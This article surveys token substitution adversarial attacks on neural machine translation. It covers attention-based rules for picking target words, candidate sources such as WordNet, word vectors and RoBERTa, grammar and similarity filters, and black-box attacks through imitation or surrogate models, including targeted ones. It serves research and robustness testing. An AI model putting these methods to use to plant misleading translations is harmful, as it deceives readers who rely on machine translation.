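# Token substitution attacks on high-attention words in machine translation

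## What is a token substitution attack on a translation model?

A token substitution attack changes one or a few words of a sentence so that a machine translation system produces a worse or different translation, while the changed sentence still reads naturally to a person. It is a kind of adversarial attack, which is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine learning model fail. Researchers first studied these attacks on images, where an attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small to see. In text, people generally notice even one altered letter, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. An attacker on text therefore looks for a change that readers will see but not find odd.

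In some of these attacks, the attacker chooses which word to replace by its attention weight, a number inside the translation model that measures how much one token contributes to the computation of another. As an invented example, an attacker could replace "bank" with "shore" in "They sat on the bank and watched the river". Few readers would find the new sentence odd, but the model now has a different word to translate and may also translate the neighbouring words differently.

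### From source tokens to target tokens

A token is a whole word or a piece of one. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) ran about half a million English words through a multilingual language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Only about 10,000 of the words came out as a single token. Replacing one word can therefore mean replacing several tokens.

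The standard neural translator has two parts. The encoder turns the source tokens x₁ … xₙ into vectors, one for each token. In the Transformer, the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each of these vectors is a row of 512 numbers. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the target tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps (the vertical bar means "given"):

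p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

One changed target token can cause errors in later ones. If a swap in the source changes the third target token, the decoder uses that changed token when it predicts the fourth and all later tokens.

### Attention

Early encoder-decoder models compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this limit by having the decoder compute a new weighted average of all the source vectors for each target word. Attention in machine translation goes back to those weights. On an English-to-French test set, the change raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU, introduced in *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), measures how many of a translation's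 word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.

The Transformer uses this formula for attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stand for queries, keys and values, three sets of vectors that the model computes from its current vectors with learned matrices. The query belongs to the token whose new vector the model is computing, and the keys and values belong to the tokens that may feed into it. For each query, the model multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The model divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because very large scores would leave almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive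 and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Self-attention in the encoder lets the vector for "bank" pick up information from "river" several words later. In cross-attention, which Vaswani and colleagues call "encoder-decoder attention", the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, so the weights connect each target token to the source tokens.

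The base Transformer has six decoder layers, each with eight parallel attention calculations ("heads"), so it produces 48 grids of cross-attention weights for one sentence. The encoder produces another 48 grids of self-attention weights. A token is therefore "high-attention" only under a stated rule for combining these weights into a single score.

The weights often look sensible. When the model of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man" while producing "l'", which is appropriate because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows. They took the weights to show which source positions matter for each target word. Attention-based attacks rely on the same interpretation and assume that changing a token the translation draws on heavily should do the most damage. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't guarantee it,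 because a weight measures how much of a value vector goes into the mix, not how far the output would move if that vector changed.

### The four steps of an attack

Most word-swapping attacks come down to four steps:

1. Rank the source tokens by how promising they are as targets. The locating rule does this, and in the attacks at issue here it uses attention weights.
2. Propose replacements for the top-ranked token. A common source of candidates is a masked language model, a model that has learned to fill a blank in a sentence.
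3. Filter out candidates that break the grammar or change the meaning too much.
4. Translate the new sentence and check whether the translation has changed enough. If it hasn't, try the next candidate or the next token.

*TextAttack* (2020), a framework for building attacks on language models from interchangeable parts, divides the work in nearly the same way. Its search method handles the ranking, its transformation generates the candidates, and its constraints filter them, for example with a grammar checker or a rule that nouns can be replaced only with nouns. Its goal function determines whether the attack has worked, for example by setting a target BLEU score. A survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), sorts attacks by the same four components.

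The filter checks that a substitution preserves the meaning of the source sentence. Michel and colleagues give the example of turning "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly". The translation changes completely, as it should, because the source now means the opposite. Without this check, an attacker could count that change as a success.

Some attacks merge the first two steps, choosing the position and the replacement in one search. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, use gradients to estimate how much changing a given token would move the attacker's objective. Their method tries the 50 most promising tokens at every position in the sentence and keeps the single best swap. An attention-based attack always needs a separate rule for choosing replacements, because attention weights rank positions but don't indicate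 which new word to put there.

### What the attacker can see, and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can use them to compute its gradients and attention weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and read the translation. Commercial translation services return translations but not attention weights, so attention-based attacks on them use a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and can inspect. The attacker finds a substitution that damages the surrogate's translation, then tries it on the victim, where it may also work.

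Evidence from 2020 suggests that attacks developed on an imitation of a translation service can also work on the service itself. Wallace and colleagues sent roughly 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German output, and trained their own models to imitate it. The imitations came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard news test, and the researchers estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. They then used the imitations to develop attacks that carried over to the real services. In one of them, changing "it's over 100°F" to "it's over 102°F" in a plea for help produced a German sentence that gave the temperature as a mild 22°C. The attacks worked in April 2020, and the services have changed since.

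The attacker's aim varies as well. An untargeted attack succeeds with any bad translation. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) added two narrower aims. A "controlled" attack removes a chosen word from the translation, and a targeted attack makes a chosen word appear in it. Targeted attacks can do far more harm. In the paper's example, translating "good morning" as "attack them" is much worse than translating it as "fish bicycle".

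Their experiments also give some idea of how much white-box access helps an attacker. It helped surprisingly little in untargeted attacks on a French-to-English model, which scored 4.74 BLEU after gradient-guided letter insertions and 4.85 after random ones. (The gap was wider for replacing letters, 4.27 against 6.98.) The models were so brittle that almost any noise broke them. White-box attacks did clearly better only when the aim was controlled or targeted. A large drop in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has found the right words to change, and a rule for locating those words needs to be compared with random choice before it can be considered effective.

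Targeted attacks have since moved from letters to whole words. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) used a white-box attack on open translation models to try to force the word for "war" into translations of 1,000 English sentences. They succeeded for 99% of the sentences in French and 84% in German. The damage can appear several words away from the edit. In another of their examples, with a milder target word, they replaced "bureaucracy" near the end of a sentence about a "rescue package", and the French for "package", earlier in the sentence, changed from "plan" to "programme".

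### Who would do this

The most obvious attacker is someone who writes text that others will read in machine translation. The author of a post or a news item can write an original that looks harmless but has a misleading translation. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, stress that such an author can plausibly deny any intent, because the source text is natural and grammatical. Their attack inserts a word instead of replacing one. It joins two sentences with a carefully chosen word so that the model leaves the second out of the translation, which worked in more than half of their trials.

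In 2017, Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Ebrahimi and colleagues trace the error to a confusion between two Arabic words that differ by one character. The public occasionally finds such errors by chance, but Wallace and colleagues worry about people who would search for them systematically.

Developers also use these attacks to test their own systems, and the newest work serves this purpose. Current translation models score so well on standard tests that the tests no longer distinguish the best models from merely good ones, so researchers make the test sentences harder. Kalikman and colleagues replace tokens one at a time, guided by the gradients of a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate. Across five target languages and three translation models, the average score on xCOMET, a learned measure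 of translation quality, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, instead train a language model to rewrite whole sentences, with rewards for bad translations and for grammatical rewrites. Quality on a similar measure fell from 0.63 to 0.48, and the rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals.

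A tester, however, has more freedom than a malicious author. In the work of Kalikman and colleagues, substitutions turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". This is acceptable for a benchmark, where the new sentence only has to be good English and hard to translate. An author who wants to tell source readers one thing and foreign readers another has to keep the original meaning, which leaves far fewer possible swaps.

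### From misspellings to word swaps

Research on breaking neural translators began with typing errors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped two adjacent letters inside each word of four letters or more in German text. People can still read such text without much trouble, but the BLEU score of Nematus, a leading system of the time, fell from 34.2 to 3.4. Real misspellings, collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, lowered it to 10.7.

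Ebrahimi and colleagues then replaced random noise with gradient-guided edits to letters. By 2019 researchers had moved on to substituting whole words. Michel and colleagues tested limiting replacements to the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the model's vector space, and other researchers drew replacements from masked language models. Attention-based attacks belong to this line of word-level work. Black-box attacks on commercial services have continued, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports relative BLEU losses of up to 64% in tests on Baidu, Ali and Google.

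Typos are easy to detect, which is the usual explanation for why attacks moved to substituting whole words, but they are harder to repair. Belinkov and Bisk ran their misspelled texts through Google Translate, then accepted the first suggestion of Google's spelling checker for every error and translated the texts again. The misspellings had lowered the French score from 43.3 BLEU to 16.7, and the checker raised it only to 21.4. It made the Czech result slightly worse. Even when a checker can't find the right correction, it can flag the text as suspicious, and a human reader can see that something is wrong.

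Word swaps also avoid the misspellings that can reveal a letter edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a letter edit only if the result was not in the model's vocabulary, since a different real word should be translated differently. Their attack therefore produced mostly strings that a spelling checker is designed to catch. In a word swap, the replacement is itself a correctly spelled word, such as "shore", so a checker that looks at words one by one won't flag it.

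## How does an attacker find the high-attention tokens?

Rules that use cross-attention to find high-attention tokens all start from the same matrix of attention weights, with one row for each target token and one column for each source token. The entry a(t, s) is the weight that connects target token t to source token s. Each row sums to 1, but column sums can vary. The rules differ mainly in how they use the matrix to rank the source tokens.

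The grid below is an invented example in which a model translates "They reached the bank" into German as "Sie erreichten das Ufer". The last column gives the probability the model assigned to each target token. One of the rules uses these probabilities.

| | They | reached | the | bank | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sie | .70 | .15 | .05 | .10 | .95 |
| erreichten | .10 | .65 | .05 | .20 | .60 |
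| das | .05 | .10 | .35 | .50 | .80 |
| Ufer | .05 | .10 | .10 | .75 | .70 |
| Column sum | .90 | 1.00 | .55 | 1.55 | |

The row for "das" puts more weight on "bank" than on "the". A real model could well do the same, as in the "l'homme" example, because the German article depends on what "bank" means. A shore is "das Ufer", but a place that keeps money is "die Bank".

### Adding up the columns

The Hybrid Attentive Attack, a method from 2022 for attacking English-to-Chinese translation, scores each source word by its column sum. With m target tokens, the score is:

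A(s) = a(1, s) + a(2, s) + … + a(m, s)

In the example, "bank" scores highest with 1.55, followed by "reached" with 1.00. Just under half of the score for "bank" (.75) comes from its own translation, "Ufer", and the other three rows contribute the remaining .80. "They" has nearly as high a peak, .70 from "Sie", but receives little attention from the rest of the translation. Summing therefore favours words that receive attention from many target words, which suits an attacker who wants one swap to disturb more than one word of the translation.

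The attack then does the same with self-attention. A second model reads only the source sentence and produces a grid b(r, s), which holds the weight on source word s when the model computes the vector for source word r. With n source words, the column sums are:

B(s) = b(1, s) + b(2, s) + … + b(n, s)

A word scores high here if the other words in its own sentence draw on it, whatever happens in the translation. The final score mixes the two sums with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

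H(s) = (1 − λ) · A(s) + λ · B(s)

Suppose, again as an invention, that the self-attention sums for the four words are .80, 1.60, .60 and 1.00, so that "reached" leads. At λ = 0 the attacker picks "bank", and at λ = 1 "reached". The lead changes hands at about λ = 0.48. (A value of 0.5 isn't quite an even mix, incidentally. The cross-attention sums add up to the number of target tokens and the self-attention sums to the number of source tokens, so cross-attention counts for more when the translation is longer than the source.)

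The attacker sorts the words by H and replaces the top ones, from one to five per sentence in the published tests.

### Starting from the first target token

Zeng and Xiong (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT* (neural machine translation), use only the first row of the grid. A left-to-right decoder carries its errors forward, so a mistake in the first token can spoil everything after it.

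They tested this idea before building an attack on it. They marked ten evenly spaced positions in each sentence, replaced words near one position at a time, and measured the damage. For both English-Chinese and English-Japanese, the damage was greatest at the front of the sentence and shrank towards the end. This held for target sentences, where the left-to-right argument applies directly, and for source sentences, where it doesn't because the encoder reads the whole source at once. Their explanation is that words at the front of the source usually correspond to words at the front of the translation. The attention weights fit this explanation, since the first target token puts most weight on the start of the source and progressively less on what follows.

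The attack itself has three steps:

1. Run the victim model on the source sentence and take the cross-attention weights of the first target token from every head.
2. Average them. With K heads, and aₖ for the weights of head k, this gives P(s) = [a₁(1, s) + … + a_K(1, s)] / K.
3. Draw the positions to attack at random, with probability P(s) for each source token.

In the example, a single draw picks "They" 70% of the time, "reached" 15%, "bank" 10% and "the" 5%. The rule doesn't always pick the most likely token, so two runs on the same sentence can attack different words.

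The rule selects tokens by attention weight, not word order. If the source were "They reached the bank yesterday" and the model began its translation with "Gestern" ("yesterday"), the largest weight in the first row would probably be on "yesterday", the last source word.

Zeng and Xiong built the attack on a training method from *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019). That method replaces a fixed share of the source tokens, a quarter in most of the experiments, or five in a sentence of twenty. Cheng and colleagues chose the source positions uniformly at random and used attention to choose the target positions. After swapping some source words, they also altered some of the target tokens that had attended to those words, so that the model would learn to handle its own earlier mistakes. If "bank" were the swapped word, dividing each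 weight in its attention column by the column's total would give "Ufer" a 48% chance of being drawn, "das" 32%, "erreichten" 13% and "Sie" 6%. Zeng and Xiong kept this framework but chose the source positions by the first target token's attention instead of uniformly at random.

Swapping a pronoun can damage a translation, so a rule that often selects "They" is not necessarily wasteful, even though pronouns have few substitutes. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, changing "he" to "she" in the Chinese for "he is a handicapped person" produced the translation "one of her handicapped people". The swap slightly changes the meaning of the source, but the error in the translation goes well beyond the pronoun.

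The rule needs the victim model's attention weights, so it is a white-box method. Zeng and Xiong suggest that word alignments from older statistical translation systems could replace attention in a black-box attack, but they leave this for later work. They also restrict the method to left-to-right decoders, because the first position has no special influence in a model that produces all target tokens at once or in an arbitrary order.

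### Working back from the least certain target token

In *Towards effectively testing machine translation systems from white-box perspectives*, Shao, Ding and colleagues (2024) present a rule that starts from the translation. The rule, WALI (short for "word alignment information"), is designed for developers who want to find bugs in their own systems. They assume that when a target token has a low probability, the model nearly chose a different one, so a small change to the corresponding source word may change the model's choice. They use attention to find that source word.

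1. Translate the sentence and record the confidence of each target token, p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).
2. Sort the target tokens from least to most confident, leaving out punctuation.
3. For each target token, find the source token with the largest weight in its row, s*(t) = argmaxₛ a(t, s). (Argmax means the position of the largest value.)
4. Keep the first five source tokens found in this way as candidates for replacement.

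In the example, the least confident target token is "erreichten", at .60. The largest weight in its row is .65, for "reached", so WALI picks "reached" first. The next target token is "Ufer", at .70, which leads to "bank". Then "das", at .80, leads to "bank" again, and "Sie" leads to "They". WALI never reaches "the", because "the" doesn't have the largest weight in any target token's row.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence containing the phrase "nearly collapsed eight years ago". The Chinese token for "years ago" had the lowest probability in the translation, and its largest attention weight was on "ago". An earlier testing tool had replaced "eight" with other numbers, which barely affected the rest of the translation.

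WALI is only loosely a high-attention rule. It ignores a word's total attention, and picks "reached" even though the column sum for "bank" is 50% larger. It also ignores how close the largest weight in a row is to the others. In the row for "das", "bank" has a weight of .50 and "the" has .35, which WALI treats the same as .95 and .02. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that aligning words by attention isn't always precise.

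Low confidence is an imperfect signal too. A model may give "erreichten" only .60 because German has other good ways to say "reached". A swap might then produce a different wording that is just as correct.

### Taking the highest weight

The simplest rule is also the oldest of the four. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, supposed that a model relying heavily on attention should suffer if an attacker replaced the word with the highest attention score, or possibly the lowest. They tried both:

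s_max = argmaxₛ score(s)  and  s_min = argminₛ score(s)

After choosing the word, they tried different replacements until the model gave a wrong answer. If the score is the column sum, the highest-attention rule picks "bank" in the example and the lowest-attention rule picks "the".

Applying the highest-attention rule to translation is an adaptation, because Hsieh and colleagues used attention to choose words only in attacks on classifiers. Those classifiers judged either whether a restaurant or shop review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. In their translation experiments, the researchers either found the weak spot by blanking out each word in turn and watching the output, or replaced a random word with a common typo. The paper therefore provides no evidence that the highest-attention rule works on translation models.

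The highest-attention word is also easier to identify in a classifier. A classifier gives a single answer, so an older recurrent one with one attention layer has just one attention weight per word. A translation model produces a new set of weights for every target token, and an attacker has to combine them before picking the highest.

### Which layer, which heads, which pieces?

The invented grid makes the task look easier than it is. The base Transformer model has 48 cross-attention grids, so an attacker has to select from them or merge them, and the published descriptions often leave out how.

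| Rule | Source of the attention weights | Layer | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Attentive Attack, translation part | surrogate translator | its only attention layer | one |
| Hybrid Attentive Attack, self-attention part | BERT, a language model | not stated | not stated |
| Zeng and Xiong | victim | not stated | averaged |
| WALI | victim | not stated | not stated |
| Hsieh and colleagues, for BERT | victim (a classifier) | first | average of 12 |

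The choice of layer can change how often an attack succeeds. Hsieh and colleagues took their weights from the first layer of BERT, a Transformer that reads text but doesn't translate. On the review classifier, replacing the highest-attention word succeeded in 17% of cases, but in under 10% when they took the weights from the last layer. The layers of a translation model may behave differently, but to repeat an attack, another researcher would still need to know which layer the weights came from.

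Research outside the attack literature is sometimes more explicit. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses attention to detect translations that have little to do with the source, and an attacker could use its method unchanged. The method averages attention over all heads in the last decoder layer, then averages the rows to give each source word a share of the total attention. In the example, the shares are .225, .25, .1375 and .3875, which add up to 1. These are the column sums divided by four, the number of target tokens, so the ranking is the same as under the summing rule.

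Averaging over heads can merge different patterns. Suppose the grid's row for "das", with weights of .05, .10, .35 and .50, is the average of two heads. The first head has weights of .05, .10, .65 and .20, and connects "das" to "the", its dictionary counterpart. The second has weights of .05, .10, .05 and .80, and connects "das" to "bank", the noun whose translation determines its gender. WALI would map "das" to "the" if it used the first head alone, and to "bank" if it used the second head or the average.

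Word pieces raise a similar problem, because models assign attention to tokens while attackers replace words. Zeng and Xiong's models, for instance, used a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces. Suppose the last source word were longer and the tokenizer split it into three pieces, with column sums of .60, .50 and .45. Their sum, 1.55, would rank the word first, as "bank" did. Their maximum, .60, would rank it third, and their average, .52, would rank it last, behind "the". None of the papers on these four rules specifies which method it used.

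The way the tokenizer splits target words also matters, at least for the summing rule, because each target token contributes one row. If the tokenizer cut "erreichten" into three pieces and each had the same weights as the present row, the score of "reached" would rise from 1.00 to 2.30 and that of "bank" from 1.55 to 1.95. The attacker would then pick "reached" only because its German translation is a long word.

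Some attention also goes to tokens that aren't words. Hsieh and colleagues print BERT's attention scores for the sentence "I truly enjoyed my visit here", and the scores of the six words add up to only 0.71. The rest presumably goes to the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input. An attacker can't replace these markers and so has to drop them from the ranking, as WALI does with punctuation.

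### Attention from a surrogate

An attacker needs access to the victim model's internals to use the rules of Zeng and Xiong or of Shao and colleagues. The Hybrid Attentive Attack assumes the attacker has no such access. It treated its three victims, the translation services of Google and Baidu and an openly available model from Helsinki, as black boxes, so none of the attention weights in its ranking came from the system under attack.

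The attention scores came from two surrogate models. The cross-attention scores came from a small English-to-Chinese translator that the researchers trained themselves. It was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that Transformers have largely replaced, with a single attention layer between encoder and decoder. Its training data was mostly film and television subtitles, about 500,000 of them, along with smaller collections of other text. The self-attention scores came from BERT, which the researchers trained further on the English side of the same data.

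The high-attention words this attack identifies are words that the LSTM and BERT attend to. The LSTM produces its own translation, which may differ from Google's, and the column sums reflect how it arrived at that translation. BERT has no target language, so its half of the score for a given English sentence would be the same if the victim translated into German.

These surrogates are less closely tied to the victim than the imitation models of Wallace and colleagues, which were trained on the victim's own translations. The Hybrid Attentive Attack depends on different models ranking the same words as important, which they may not do even for a simple sentence. For "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM classifier of Hsieh and colleagues gave its highest score to "enjoyed" (0.53), while BERT gave its highest to "truly" (0.23). This is one sentence from a task other than translation, but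 an attacker who used either model as a surrogate for the other would have replaced the wrong word.

The victim does influence the ranking through λ. The researchers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 1,000 validation sentences and kept the one that lowered the victim's BLEU score the most. That value was 0.68 for Google, 0.47 for Baidu and 0.41 for the Helsinki model. With the invented self-attention sums from earlier, the Google setting would select "reached" and the other two would select "bank". Once λ is fixed, the attacker can rank the words of a new sentence without querying the victim.

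In the published formula, λ multiplies the self-attention sum, so a value of 0.68 gives self-attention the larger weight for Google. But the accompanying text says that translation attention worked better on Google and self-attention on the other two. Either the formula or the interpretation must be reversed, so the values can't show which kind of attention is the better guide to a given victim.

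## How is the replacement chosen, and why does the sentence stay grammatical?

After the attacker chooses "bank" as the target, a replacement rule selects the new word. Most rules take candidate words from a source and filter out those that don't fit.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of replacements is a thesaurus. Attackers of English text generally use WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. One set for "recommend" means "express a good opinion of" and contains "commend". Another means "push for something" and contains "urge" and "advocate". In a film review that reads "I highly recommend it", only "commend" keeps the meaning, but an attack that pools the sets may just as easily pick "urge". Chiang and Lee (2022), who give this example in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution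 Attacks?*, sorted 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, a WordNet-based attack on text classifiers. The new word was a synonym for the wrong sense in 75% of the swaps and for the right sense in only 20%.

Another source of candidates is a word-vector space, in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The attacker takes the nearest neighbours of the original word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, draw ten candidates per word from such a space and warn that these can include antonyms, because opposites also occur in similar contexts. Some attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart.

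Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are the third common source of replacements. The attacker can mask the word and take the model's most probable fillers, or leave the word in place and take the model's predictions for that position. A masked word has to be predicted from context alone, and "bridge" or "grass" fits "They sat on the ___ and watched the river" as well as "shore" does. If the word stays in, the predictions should lean towards words that resemble it.

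Chiang and Lee took words that an attack on a news classifier had replaced and compared lists of 30 candidate replacements from these sources. The table gives the average number of each kind of candidate per list.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
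| BERT, word blanked out | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

With the word blanked out, at most 8 lists in 100 contained even one synonym for the right sense. The count is strict, because "anything else" covers every word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym, an antonym or a form of the original. "Shore" would probably be counted there too, since a shore is similar to a bank but not quite the same. Chiang and Lee describe most of the words in this category as unrelated to the original, but they didn't have human raters judge them.

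### Mask, fill and compare

The Hybrid Attentive Attack takes its candidates from RoBERTa and chooses among them with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. For a single word, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Blank out the word with the highest attention score.
2. Have RoBERTa fill the blank, and keep a fixed number of its most probable sentences.
3. Drop any sentence that is identical to the original.
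4. Encode the original as a vector u and each candidate sentence as a vector v, and compute their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|). It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest similarity.

Suppose RoBERTa proposes "bridge", "bench" and "shore", ranked from most to least likely, and the resulting sentences have similarities of .88, .84 and .93 to the original (these numbers are invented). The attack picks "shore" because it gives the highest similarity, even though RoBERTa ranked it last of the three.

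The published description is inconsistent about how the attack masks words when it replaces several in one sentence. The text describes masking them one at a time, but the pseudocode masks them all at once. The difference affects the quality of the result, because a model filling five blanks in a fourteen-word sentence has much less context for each.

None of these steps involves the victim model. The attack picks the candidate closest to the original, which should on average change the translation least, and relies on the choice of position to degrade the translation. Other attacks rely more on the choice of replacement. Cheng and colleagues also take candidates from a language model that uses the context on both sides, but they choose among them with the gradient of the translation loss. Zhang and colleagues translate each changed sentence into the target language and back, and keep the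 candidate whose sentence is recovered least accurately.

To test the replacement rule separately, the researchers behind the Hybrid Attentive Attack kept the positions fixed and compared four ways of filling them:

- the full procedure above
- RoBERTa's filler without the similarity step
- a WordNet synonym
- the nearest neighbour in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors

The full procedure preserved the meaning of the source best, but its advantage over plain filling is largely a result of how the paper measures preservation, which is partly with the same sentence encoder that the procedure uses to choose words. Plain filling presumably takes RoBERTa's first choice, which is normally among the candidates that the full procedure compares, so the full procedure can hardly score lower on that measure. The comparisons with WordNet and GloVe are more informative because those rules draw on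 different candidates, but the full procedure is still the only one that chooses words by encoder similarity. The paper also concludes that the full procedure's sentences are more grammatical than those of the other rules, but neither of its preservation measures, encoder similarity and BLEU between the old and new source sentences, tests grammar directly.

### Why "shore" fits where "bank" stood

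Grammar mostly constrains a word's category and form, and thousands of words share the same category and form. "Bank" and "shore" are both singular common nouns, so either can follow "the" or appear in a phrase after "on". Replacing "bank" with "shore" in "The bank was muddy" keeps the subject singular, so "was" still agrees with it. No other word has to change, because English nouns have no grammatical gender and take the same form as subject or object. The word order stays the same because the attacker replaces only the word in one position.

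A part-of-speech filter keeps only candidates with the same tag as the original word. Shao and colleagues reused the replacement rules of three testing tools for WALI. One of them, SIT, applies only the part-of-speech filter to the words BERT suggests. Another, TransRepair, also parses the sentence to find how its words depend on one another, and rejects swaps that change this structure.

Masked language models tend to produce grammatical fillers even without a filter. They are trained on mostly grammatical text, so they assign a low probability to a plural noun before "was". A thesaurus can't make this adjustment because its entries don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

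### Where the grammar breaks

The English indefinite article depends on the sound that follows it. An attacker who replaces "bank" with "embankment" in "They reached a bank" gets "a embankment", since the attack changes only one word. A masked language model would probably avoid the error by ranking "embankment" low, but then the attacker loses a good candidate because of the article before it.

Part-of-speech tags also miss some distinctions that affect grammar. "Bank" and "sand" are both singular nouns, but "sand" is a mass noun and doesn't normally take "a". Replacing "bank" with "sand" therefore works in "They sat on the bank" but not in "They sat on a bank". A filter that compares only the two nouns' tags would accept both replacements.

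Verbs are harder to replace than nouns because a verb determines what can follow it. "Reached" and "arrived" are past-tense verbs with similar meanings, but "They arrived the bank" needs an "at". The wrong-sense swap from "recommend" to "urge" has a similar problem, because English speakers usually urge someone to do something, and "I highly urge it" sounds wrong. This should matter especially for attention-based attacks, since the Hybrid Attentive Attack replaced a larger share of verbs than the methods it was compared with.

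In fixed phrases, a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Replacing "bank" with "shore" turns "You can bank on her", which means that she is reliable, into the meaningless "You can shore on her". A tag filter may miss this because "shore" is also a verb, as in "shore up a wall". The same replacement turns "bank holiday", a day off work, into "shore holiday", which is grammatical but means a trip to the sea.

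Languages with gender and case allow far fewer grammatical one-word swaps. German "Ufer" ("shore") is neuter and "Küste" ("coast") is feminine, so replacing only the noun in "Sie erreichten das Ufer" gives "das Küste", where the article should be "die". In Russian, "they sat on the shore" is "oni sideli na beregu", where the noun's ending marks location. The dictionary form of "beach" is "plyazh", but "na plyazh" means "onto the beach", which doesn't fit with sitting, so the attacker needs "na plyazhe". An attack on such a source language has to inflect the new word and often has to change neighbouring words too, which makes it more than a one-word swap.

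### Grammatical, natural and meaning-preserving

A sentence can be grammatical but sound unnatural, or be grammatical and natural but differ in meaning from the original. Papers on these attacks often do not distinguish between grammaticality, naturalness and preservation of meaning. The examples below are invented variants of "They sat on the bank and watched the river".

| Changed sentence | Grammatical | Natural | Same meaning |
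|---|---|---|---|
| They sat on the bridge and watched the river | yes | yes | no |
| They sat on the brink and watched the river | yes | no | roughly |
| They sat on the bank and watching the river | no | no | yes |

Masked language models tend to make the error in the first row. In Chiang and Lee's test, BERT's candidates included antonyms, which usually fit the grammar and sound fluent. Thesaurus swaps are more prone to the error in the second row. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a thesis that includes the Hybrid Attentive Attack, criticizes synonym-based attacks because their sentences can be syntactically correct and still not flow.

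In an example from Zhang and colleagues, replacing "win" with "lost" in "John Biden just win the election" corrected the grammar but reversed the meaning. In October 2020, Google gave both sentences the same Chinese translation, which said that Biden had just won. This is a real translation error, but the swap didn't preserve the meaning of the source, so a correct system should have changed its output.

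Their own method doesn't always preserve meaning either. In one Chinese example, it replaces a phrase meaning "high and new technologies" with one meaning "high-level leadership". This changes the stated cause of the development of Asia, Europe and America, yet they present it as a synonym substitution.

Developers testing their own systems can accept some changes of meaning. CAT, the third tool whose rule Shao and colleagues reused, replaced "eight" with other numbers in "eight years ago". Only the number should then change in the translation, so any other difference may point to a bug.

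### What the filters catch

Similarity filters are meant to protect meaning. The usual filter rejects a swap if the cosine similarity between the old and new words' vectors is below a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested how well this separates right-sense synonyms from other candidates, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With counter-fitted vectors, the filter scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.90 against random common words, and 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore tends to remove true synonyms before it removes the swaps that are likely to break the grammar.

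CAT requires the vectors for the original word and its replacement to have a similarity of at least 0.85. BERT computes each vector from the word in its sentence, which should help distinguish word senses. The numbers that replaced "eight" passed this test.

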